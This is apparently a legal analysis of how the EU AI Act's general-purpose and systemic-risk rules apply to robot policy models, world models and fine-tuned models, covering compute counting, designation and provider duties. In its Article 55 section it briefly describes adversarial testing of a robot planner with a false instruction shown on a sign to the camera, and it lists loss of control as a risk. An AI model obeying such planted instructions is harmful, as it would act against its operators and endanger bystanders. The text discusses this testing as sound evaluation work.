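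The argument for using paragraph 20 is that a policy model can handle many kinds of objects, follow written instructions and work on several kinds of robot. This argument is weaker if the model often fails outside familiar settings. A policy model that can only sort car parts is clearly not general-purpose. One that also answers questions in text, as Gemini Robotics 1.5 does, meets the language part of the criterion and is probably general-purpose. The guidelines do not cover a network that could generate text but whose provider gives users no access to that ability.

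Genie 4 generates video from a text description, so its output is on the Commission's list. Its characters' speech may also count as generated language, because the guidelines include song lyrics and even the incoherent speech of a sound-effects generator, although the models that produce these are out of scope because their tasks are narrow. The compute threshold is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because the billion-parameter image generator in the Commission's example already reached about 10^23 FLOP. It remains unclear whether Genie 4 can perform enough distinct tasks.

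Marble is a borderline case because the criterion does not mention 3D scenes. World Labs lets users export video, but graphics software can produce that video from a finished scene, and the criterion concerns what the model itself can generate. But the Commission's reason for including text-to-image models, that varied visual output can serve many tasks, applies just as well to a model that turns text into rooms and landscapes. The Commission also applies the criterion loosely to image generation in its own examples. It finds that a network for sharpening images meets the criterion, even though such a network needs no text input, and then excludes it as narrow.

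The case for classifying V-JEPA 2 as general-purpose is the weakest under the guidelines. If its developers place on the market a version that includes a language model and answers questions about video, that version needs its own assessment and would meet the language part of the criterion.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects debate and litigation over whether particular models are general and versatile enough to qualify. It also points out that the criterion can cover specialised systems whose makers never thought of them as general-purpose.

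### ESM3, a broad model without human language

The closest published precedent for classifying robot policies and latent world models comes from biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 represents a protein's sequence of building blocks, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. A user supplies some of this information, and the model fills in the rest. It can therefore design new proteins, predict structures and annotate functions, which is a broad range of work within one science.

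Qureshi and colleagues want the Act's heavier duties to cover ESM3 because it might make several steps in developing a biological weapon easier, though they acknowledge that their ratings of those steps are subjective. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk, and they find the Act ambiguous on whether ESM3 is one. Recital 98 supports inclusion, since even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But Recital 99, which mentions text, audio, images and video, seems written with human language in mind, and the Act does not define "significant generality" in a way that settles whether breadth within one field is enough.

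They think the guidelines resolve this ambiguity by excluding ESM3, which does not generate human language. They also think ESM3 closely matches the example about physical systems. And they argue that if a music generator that produces sung lyrics is too narrow, a model with no human language at all cannot qualify. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

The study's compute figure for the smallest model, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP or ten times the threshold, needs correcting. The study reports 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, and by the Commission's formula, a single pass through those tokens takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 165 times less. The published figure probably belongs to the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters and would use that much compute in a little over two passes. The small model, the only one available to download,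 would then probably fail the compute part of the test as well as the language part. This weakens the study's claim that only the language part excludes the small model, though the claim still holds for the largest one.

The study proposes four remedies, which can be combined:

1. The Commission could read "generality" and "distinct tasks" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose under Article 3(63), and then designate it as a systemic-risk model.
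2. It could revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement, adding an exception, or recognising models that perform many distinct tasks within one specialised field.
3. EU lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose.
4. Other EU laws could cover the danger, such as the export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act.

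Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. They do not discuss paragraph 20, which already allows the Commission to treat a model that fails the criterion as general-purpose. That paragraph makes their first remedy more feasible than they suggest, because the Commission could broaden its reading without contradicting its guidelines.

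The second remedy, a test of breadth within a specialised field, matters most for robots. Under it, a policy model that folds, sorts, carries and cleans could count as general-purpose, and perhaps so could a latent world model that predicts changes in many kinds of scene. A policy model has a somewhat stronger claim to generality than ESM3, because it usually takes instructions in ordinary language and household work covers more varied situations than protein design. But Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. It doesn't mention robot movements, so a regulator would have less in the text to rely on for a robot model.

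### Duties under Article 53

A provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53(1). Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended text in force since 27 July 2026, lists the same four.

Point (a) requires technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers.

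Under point (b), the provider must give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. If a policy model is general-purpose, a robot maker that buys it can use this information to learn about the model's abilities and limits before connecting it to a heavy robot arm.

Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have reserved their rights against text and data mining. Point (d) requires it to publish a summary of the training content. These duties could be demanding for a world model that learned from internet video, and lighter for a policy model trained mainly on recordings from the company's own robots. If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the guidelines do not require the provider to retrain it. They also allow for missing information about the model's training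 data, as long as the provider discloses and justifies the gaps.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. This would apply to Physical Intelligence or Galaxea if either offered a qualifying model in the EU.

None of this obliges a provider to run particular safety tests unless its model carries systemic risk.

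### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models are exempt from points (a) and (b) and from the duty to appoint a representative, unless the model is classified as having systemic risk. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about where the data came from.

For a model to qualify, its provider must publish information on the model's architecture and use as well as its parameters. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. It can require users to credit the original developer or to share modified versions on the same terms, and it can place proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires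 a separate agreement once a product has many users.

The European Commission also looks at how the provider makes money. It rules out the exemption if users must buy support to access the model, or if the model is available only on the provider's own platform and users must pay for it or see paid advertisements. A robotics company that puts its policy model online for universities but charges manufacturers for a licence would therefore have to meet all the Article 53 duties, if the model is general-purpose. If it released the same model free to everyone under a qualifying licence, a robot maker would have no right to the information under point (b) and would have to work from the published parameters and instructions.

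## When a general-purpose model carries systemic risk

A general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class by crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or the European Commission can place it there by an individual decision, called a designation. Its provider then has extra duties under Article 55.

### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this bar to change as the field advances.

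Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", from the developer of a model, through the companies that build it into products, to the people who use those products.

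Only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk, so a policy model that outputs only robot movements is probably outside the class, however much compute was used to train it and however many robots it controls. Like the basic duties, the extra duties for models with systemic risk still apply when a general-purpose model is built into a robot, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*.

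### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, bases the presumption of high-impact capabilities on the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. The threshold is a hundred times the figure in the Commission's test for general-purpose models. As worded, Article 51(1)(a) would also cover a model trained with less compute if it matched the most advanced models. But under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends only on compute until the Commission adds other measures by delegated act, a supplementary rule the Act empowers it to adopt.

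A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips to a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute before the main run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking its compute use, including after release. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains the method. Providers submit it through the secure platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as carrying systemic risk and can fine the provider.

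A provider can contest the classification in the same notification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it bears the burden of proving that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also asks for details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 10^27.

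The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument that a model poses no systemic risk. For example, if a company claimed that its robot planner posed no such risk because every robot had a speed limit and an emergency stop, the Commission would reject the claim. In its view, the risk is still there and the provider has to keep managing it, although the same safeguards may help the company meet its duties under Article 55.

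Those duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The panel now has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

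The first criteria for systemic risk in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, concern the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. Robot policy models are small by these measures. For example, π0.7 has fewer than five billion parameters. A case for designating a robot model or world model would probably rest on the later criteria, which cover modalities, autonomy, tools and reach.

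Modalities are the kinds of input and output a model handles. The annex's examples do not include robot actions, but the list is open because it is introduced by "such as". A model family like Cosmos 3, which handles language, video and robot actions together, would give the Commission more to consider than a model that only generates video.

The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. This applies most clearly to planners such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can work through a task for several minutes without a person approving each step and acts by calling other software. A policy model also moves a robot without approval, but usually within one short task that someone else has set. It is unclear whether the robot's arm counts as a tool or is just where the output goes. Genie 4 scores low on both autonomy and tool use because it generates a scene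 in which the user makes the decisions.

The same planner can direct a toy car or a crane, depending on which commands a robot maker connects to it. In its questions and answers, the European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risk through "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it do more. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes that a model has clear boundaries when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, which is often untrue of agents. The provider and the Commission may therefore have to assess a planner's risks before anyone knows which machines it will control.

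Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. A robot model sold to forty manufacturers would have only forty business users. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion, and a popular world model for games could have millions of them.

Whether reach alone is enough is disputed. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's research service, that the Act allows the Commission to consider reach even for models that are not at the technological frontier. Their main concern is bias: a language model that slightly slants its answers may do little harm to one user but could shift public opinion if millions rely on it. Recital 111 of the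 Act supports their reading, because it treats high-impact capabilities and "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as alternatives. Article 3(65) fits their reading less well, because it requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. But Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for an equivalent "impact". The Commission could defend a designation more easily if it could point to an advanced capability as well as a large number of users.

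The provider of a designated model takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

### What Recital 110 establishes about robots

The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that international approaches have identified. These include the effects of interaction and tool use, for example "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure".

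This is a strong reason to read systemic risk as covering more than information hazards, such as weapon instructions or a flood of false news. If a planner already carries systemic risk, its provider has good reason to include robot control in the risk assessment. The Commission could also cite the recital to support a designation.

The recital describes risks from general-purpose models without changing the test for which models are general-purpose, so not every model that can move a machine carries systemic risk. It presents physical control as an example of tool use, which best fits a language model that controls machines through other software, such as a planner that directs a humanoid or a chatbot with access to a waterworks' pumps. The phrase "control physical systems" is broad enough to include a policy model, but the fit is looser because moving a robot is that model's ordinary output.

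The recital also leaves unclear how much harm a systemic risk must involve. A towel-folding robot is a physical system, but elsewhere the recital refers to major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". Robot control is more likely to matter for systemic risk if many robots could fail together, or if they work in places like power stations.

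### How to count cumulative training compute

Under Recital 111, the total for the 10^25 threshold includes compute used for all activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (data that a computer produced rather than recorded). The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule, with exceptions, that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The robot examples in the table are illustrations.

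| Use of compute | Include it? | Example for a robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning the model | Yes | Training on recorded demonstrations |
| Earlier training of weights that the model reuses | Yes | The Gemma language model inside π0.7 |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples | Private video of simulated kitchens |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | A simulated dataset anyone can download |
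| Training an auxiliary model | No | A network that scores how well a robot folded a towel |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | A large policy model that a smaller one learns to imitate |
| Purely diagnostic tests | No | Counting a finished policy's failures in simulation |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | No | A failed attempt at generating useful video |

The compute used to generate discarded samples counts toward the total because the provider needed those samples to find the good ones. If a provider generates 100 clips and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic data because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Providers must also count every operation equally, so using less precise numbers, as many do to save time, does not reduce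 the total.

If a developer uses a world model to generate a thousand simulated kitchens, the compute counts toward the systemic-risk threshold when the footage is for training a policy, but not when it is only for testing the finished policy. The two uses overlap when the developer tests a policy, trains it further on the scenes where it failed and then tests it again. In that case, at least the compute used to generate the training footage should count, and there is a good argument for including the compute for scenes the developer generated and rejected while looking for those failures.

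The guidelines are less clear about conventional simulators. They refer to the "forward passes" that generate synthetic data, meaning the runs of a neural network from input to output. A physics engine such as Isaac Sim calculates how a box falls with floating-point operations but no forward passes. Those operations still seem to count under the general rule, which includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

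### A robot model trained on a million hours of generated video

Suppose a company uses a video world model with 14 billion parameters to make one million hours of private training footage for a robot model. Suppose also that the world model performs 200,000 token-passes for each second of footage, for example by processing 4,000 tokens 50 times each as it turns noise into a picture.

Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, but generating video requires only the forward pass, which takes about two:

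2 × (14 × 10^9) × 200,000 = 5.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second of footage

A million hours is 3.6 × 10^9 seconds, so the total is:

(5.6 × 10^15) × (3.6 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute used for the footage alone brings the robot model to twice the threshold, which it would cross at about 496,000 hours of video. Keeping only the best 100,000 hours would not lower this total, because the compute used for the discarded footage also counts.

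If the robot model itself had 5 billion parameters and were trained on 5 trillion tokens, that training would take 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the combined total.

This matters only if the robot model is general-purpose. Generating the footage cannot help it qualify, because that computation does not directly update the robot model's parameters and so does not count towards the 10^23 FLOP test. If the robot model outputs only movements, it probably fails that test's output requirement, and the 2 × 10^25 FLOP have no legal effect under Article 51. If it can also answer questions in text and has the necessary breadth, it is probably general-purpose. The Act then presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and the two-week period starts as soon as the company knows that its planned footage will take the model over the threshold.

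The company might respond that the world model is "auxiliary". The guidelines give reward models and value functions as examples of auxiliary models, which help to train another model by evaluating its performance. A world model used only to train another model has a similar supporting role, but it is closer to a parent model in distillation because it supplies the training material. The label makes little difference here, because the guidelines exempt the compute used to train either kind of model. If the world model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 4 per cent of the compute used to make the footage.

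Both exemptions concern the training of the helper model, so neither extends to the footage. A separate rule expressly requires providers to count the forward passes that generate private data. If the company used the world model's weights as the starting point for the robot model, it would also have to count the world model's training.

Publishing the footage would have a much larger effect, since the company could then leave out all 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The robot model and its risks would be exactly the same. Buying private footage from another company would probably not help, because the guidelines do not limit the rule to data the provider generated itself. However, the buyer might struggle to find out how much compute the seller had used.

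The company's best option is probably to rebut the presumption. It could argue that almost all the compute went into generating images, and that a 5-billion-parameter model trained on them falls far short of the most advanced models in language, science or programming. That argument should be persuasive if the Commission compares the robot model with general-purpose models as a whole. It would be weaker if the model were the world's best at controlling robots and the Commission compared it with other robot models. Article 3(64) does not specify which models to use for the comparison, although Recital 111 refers to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" without dividing them by field.

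### One faulty model in a fleet of robots

Suppose that 50,000 delivery robots run the same model for eight hours a day, and that an update introduces a fault that makes each robot misjudge a kerb once in 10,000 hours. A single robot would make this mistake about once every three and a half years, so its owner might never notice a pattern, but it would happen 40 times a day across the fleet.

The fault has clearly spread at scale, but less clearly "across the value chain". If one company develops the model, builds the robots and runs them, the fault spreads from copy to copy within that company. If the developer sells the model to thirty manufacturers whose robots work in shops, hospitals and warehouses, the fault travels down the chain. The Act does not define "propagated", and a court could decide that either case qualifies, though the wording fits the second much better.

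It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A simple controller with no general abilities could misjudge kerbs in just as many machines, and product safety law already covers such defects. The argument for systemic risk is stronger if the danger comes from the capabilities that make the model advanced. For instance, a planner might misinterpret a citywide flood warning, work out a detailed plan from it and send thousands of robots to block the same bridges. That would also resemble the chain reactions in Recital 110 more closely than 40 separate accidents a day would.

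The usual measures of reach would miss much of the danger in either case. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, and they propose that providers of widely used models report monthly user counts. Those counts would not include a pedestrian whom a robot knocks over. They expressly leave out a definition based on where a model is used, such as in infrastructure or healthcare, which is the one that suits robots. They also conclude that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. That is reasonable for the gradual effects of biased chatbots, but it hardly applies to machines that can all make the same dangerous movement on the same day.

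An ordinary fault in a fleet is therefore unlikely to be a systemic risk under the current definition, even if it injures many people. The risk would come closer to the definition if many manufacturers used the same highly capable general-purpose model and the harm arose from that model's ability to plan and act.

### The threshold and designations so far

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute. The European Commission (2025) presented six external studies, one of which concerns training compute thresholds. But as at 27 July 2026, Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and no delegated act changing the figure or adding benchmarks appears to be public. The summary in MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*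 does not mention the threshold among the priorities for 2026 either. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the robot model with a million hours of generated footage would no longer meet the presumption.

The Commission has had the power to designate models as having systemic risk since 2 August 2025. No confirmed designation decision appears to be public, and neither does the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. The class may still contain models, because a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to it without a Commission decision.

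According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of the AI Office's first formal requests for information concerned safety, security and external evaluation, and went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, five days later than Mätzler does. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests, so it is unknown whether any concerned a robot or world model.

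## Who is responsible when a general model is adapted for a robot

Many robot policy models start as general vision-language models that another company trained. Physical Intelligence, for example, built π0.7 around a Gemma 3 model from Google. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a company can modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. The Act doesn't specify when that company becomes the new model's provider, but the European Commission's scope guidelines do.

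### The test for modifying another company's model

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission compares this to EU product law, which may treat a product as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

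As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that cannot be expected to know the original figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed limit instead:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk (a third of 10^25)
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not (a third of 10^23)

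The main criterion is relative because training on the same data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one, and the Commission wanted to treat both equally. The fixed limits do not adjust for model size. If the original model took 10^24 FLOP to train and carries no systemic risk, a company that knows this figure can use up to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP on robot training, while one that doesn't has a limit ten times lower. With 10^23 FLOP of robot training, the second company would exceed its limit only because the original developer did not disclose how much computation it used.

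A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data used for the modification. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for such models, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change the risk.

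### Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of robot data

Take the earlier example of a language model with 7 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, and suppose that it also accepts images. A robotics company fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of robot data. The original training took 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP, and by the same rule of thumb the robot training takes:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

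The modification used 0.33 per cent of the original compute. To exceed a third, the company would need more than 1 trillion tokens of robot data, a hundred times the 10 billion it used. If each second of recording produced 1,000 tokens, 10 billion tokens would be about 2,800 hours of robot work, and 1 trillion would be almost 32 years of continuous work. The robot training also falls below the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, at about 1.3 per cent of it.

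Under the criterion, the robotics company is therefore not a provider of a general-purpose model, even though it adapted a model that could only describe a cup in a photograph into one that can pick up the cup.

π0.7 is harder to assess because Physical Intelligence added a separate action expert to the Gemma model. The guidelines do not make clear whether adding a network counts as modifying the old model or building a new one from its parts. If it counts as a modification, and every parameter processed every token, the robot training would exceed a third once it used about 27 tokens for every 100 in Gemma's original training. But π0.7 outputs only movements and is probably not general-purpose, in which case Physical Intelligence has no model duties however much compute it used.

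### What the compute criterion misses

When the Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose, it considers both compute and the kind of output. Its criterion for modifications is a compute ratio alone, so gaining the ability to move objects does not affect the result, even though it looks like a significant change in capabilities.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as potentially useful for fine-tuning, but possibly insufficient for other modifications that substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without much computation. The robot example suggests that fine-tuning can have the same problem.

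The original model may already have had much of the ability. Gemini 2.0 could control robots by writing code, without any training on robot movements, so part of what fine-tuning does may be to connect an existing understanding of objects to a set of motors. This explanation is plausible, but how much it accounts for will vary from model to model. A developer could find out by testing the model before and after robot training, and could then answer the Commission's question about capabilities more directly than with a FLOP count.

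Another reply is that the danger depends on the machine, which product safety law covers. This is a good reason not to impose the full set of model duties on every company that fine-tunes a robot model, but it is not evidence that the model has hardly changed.

The Commission could still treat the robotics company as a provider at 0.33 per cent, because the criterion is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. It argues that modifications above the one-third threshold are likely to be significant, but it does not rule out that smaller ones could be. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says companies that fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company at 0.33 per cent could reasonably rely on that answer, but the EU's Court of Justice would not have to follow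 it, because both the significant-change test and the one-third figure come from the Commission rather than the Act.

Training a model for a robot can also make the model less general, for instance if it stops producing language. That is a significant change too, but the resulting model may no longer be general-purpose, in which case the Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to it.

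The guidelines also do not specify how to count successive modifications. Suppose one company trains a model on warehouse recordings, using 20 per cent of the compute used to train the original model, and a second company then trains it on hospital recordings, using another 20 per cent. The modifications total 40 per cent of the original compute, although neither company used more than a third.

The AI Office's questions and answers do not appear to have changed the test in 2026. The European Commission repeats the one-third criterion and both fixed limits in them, and says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a news report on the questions and answers, mentions the level of modification and operational control as factors but reports no new threshold.

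### When a developer adapts its own model

The one-third criterion does not apply to a developer that adapts its own model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model.

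The European Commission notes in its questions and answers that developers often make small changes to models after release, and also sell heavily retrained versions under new names. It found no good way to decide which changes create a new model, so for now it treats all versions from the same provider and pre-training run as one model. A new product name therefore doesn't prove that a model is legally new, and outsiders may need unpublished training details to tell whether it is.

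If the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model did the same robot training itself, its existing duties would continue and cover the robot version. The table compares the possible outcomes, assuming that the adapted model still answers questions in text and is general-purpose.

| | Developer adapts its own model | Another company uses a third of the original compute or less | Another company uses more than a third |
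|---|---|---|---|
| Is the adapting company a provider of the adapted model? | Yes, its existing duties continue | Normally no | Yes |
| Documentation of the robot training | The developer updates its existing documentation | No duty for the adapting company | The adapting company documents its modification |
| Copyright policy for the robot data | The developer's policy applies | No duty for the adapting company | The adapting company needs a policy for the data it used |
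| If the original carries systemic risk | The developer must assess and reduce the risks of the robot version too | No systemic-risk duties for the adapting company | The adapting company must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties |

Even if the developer and the outside company used identical data and produced almost identical networks, only the developer would have to document the robot training. For example, Google and Physical Intelligence both used Gemma to build policy models that output only movements. Google's duties for a general-purpose Gemma model may extend to Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, but Physical Intelligence probably has no such duties for π0.7.

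The lifecycle rule can also benefit a developer. The Commission accepts that the August 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 may still apply to new versions of those models. A developer could release a robot version of one of its older models in late 2026 and still have until August 2027 to document it. Another company that used more than a third of the original compute to adapt the same model would probably have to comply as soon as it released the result.

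It is not always clear who modified a model. Customers of Physical Intelligence's online service, for example, fine-tune the company's models on their own recordings. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control over the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor. If Physical Intelligence keeps the weights, it may count as the modifier, even though the customer chose the data. A robot maker that adapts a copy under its own control is more likely to count as the modifier, but fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations would fall far below the threshold.

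### Selling the robot in the EU

A robotics company that supplies a general-purpose model to a robot maker in the EU is the model's provider. The robot maker's duties concern the finished system. A warehouse that only buys the robot is not a model provider and does not have to check whether the model complies.

If the robot maker trained the general-purpose model itself, selling the first robot in the EU also places the model on the market. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls this a significant legal fiction and criticises the guidelines for not clarifying its limits. One unclear case is a robot that contains only a small model distilled from a large, unreleased one. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to define a model's boundaries.

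A company would not avoid the model duties by selling a robot's services instead of the robot. The European Commission considers internal use enough to trigger these duties if it is essential to a service for others, which would cover a cleaning company that keeps its robots and charges customers for cleaning.

Models supplied outside the EU can also come under the Act. Suppose an American company sells a general-purpose model to a South Korean robot maker, which builds it into robots and ships them to Germany. The model enters the EU market with the robots, and the American company is its provider, although it has never sold anything in Europe.

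The American company can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU, including in products intended for the EU market. If the South Korean company sells its robots there anyway, it becomes the provider of the model. The Commission lets companies that modify a model document only the modification, but it doesn't extend this limit to companies that simply build a model into a product. The South Korean company might therefore have to document months of training that it never saw, which could be a heavy burden, so it should check the model's licence before selling robots in the EU.

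### What the robot maker is entitled to know

Unless the open-source exemption applies, the European Commission expects providers of general-purpose models to give robot makers the required information without being asked. It includes:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses
- its architecture, parameters, inputs and outputs
- instructions for integration, including the necessary tools and infrastructure
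- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected and prepared them

This information would help an engineer connect a model to a robot arm. But the Commission's list doesn't include physical test results, such as how often the arm drops a glass or how it reacts when someone reaches across its path. A robot maker that wants those results should ask for them in its contract.

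The company that licenses out the original model can also protect itself by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that licensors consider audit rights, limits on fine-tuning, a duty on the licensee to supply documentation, and compensation if the licensee's breach leads to a fine for the licensor. Orrick warns that such terms could cause problems for open-source models. A licence that restricted fine-tuning would probably forfeit the open-source exemption, since the Commission requires open-source licences to let anyone modify the model freely.

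The robot maker's position is weakest when another company sits between it and the original developer. Suppose it buys the model that the robotics company fine-tuned on 10 billion tokens of robot data. The original developer must provide information about the general-purpose model but may know nothing about the robot data. The robotics company knows that data, but it used far less than a third of the original compute, so it is normally not a provider and has no duty under the model rules to share what it knows. The robot maker could therefore receive full information about the original model's training and none about the fine-tuning for robot control.

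## What evaluations a systemic-risk model must undergo

The AI Act sets out the extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk in a few lines and lists no tests. A voluntary code of practice provides the detail. It lists control of physical systems as a possible source of risk but prescribes no test for it.

### The four duties in Article 55

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

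Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. To test a robot planner, for example, a tester might hold a sign with a false instruction in front of the robot's camera.

Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, whether those risks come from the model's development, release or use.

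Under point (c), the provider must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. In some cases it must also inform national authorities. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The "standardised protocols" in point (a) largely do not exist yet. Christoph (2026) reported in February, in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, that the European standards bodies were working mainly on high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. Until a harmonised European standard is available, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

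### The safety framework

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for providers of systemic-risk models. Companies that sign it make ten commitments, but keeping them is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

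The chapter covers models, not AI systems, but under it providers should also consider the system architecture and other software around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. This can include a robot's control software. The passage does not mention the machine itself.

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework contains the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the division of responsibilities, and estimates of when future models will reach higher levels of risk. It also sets the points in a model's life at which the company will run quicker, lighter tests. These points can depend, for instance, on training compute or on the tools a model can use. A company could therefore run such tests when it first connects a model to a robot, but the Code does not require this.

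The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must review the framework at least once a year. The company must also complete the full risk assessment before release, even if it has run the lighter tests.

### Which risks the provider must assess

Every signatory must assess four risks, regardless of what its model is for:

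- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

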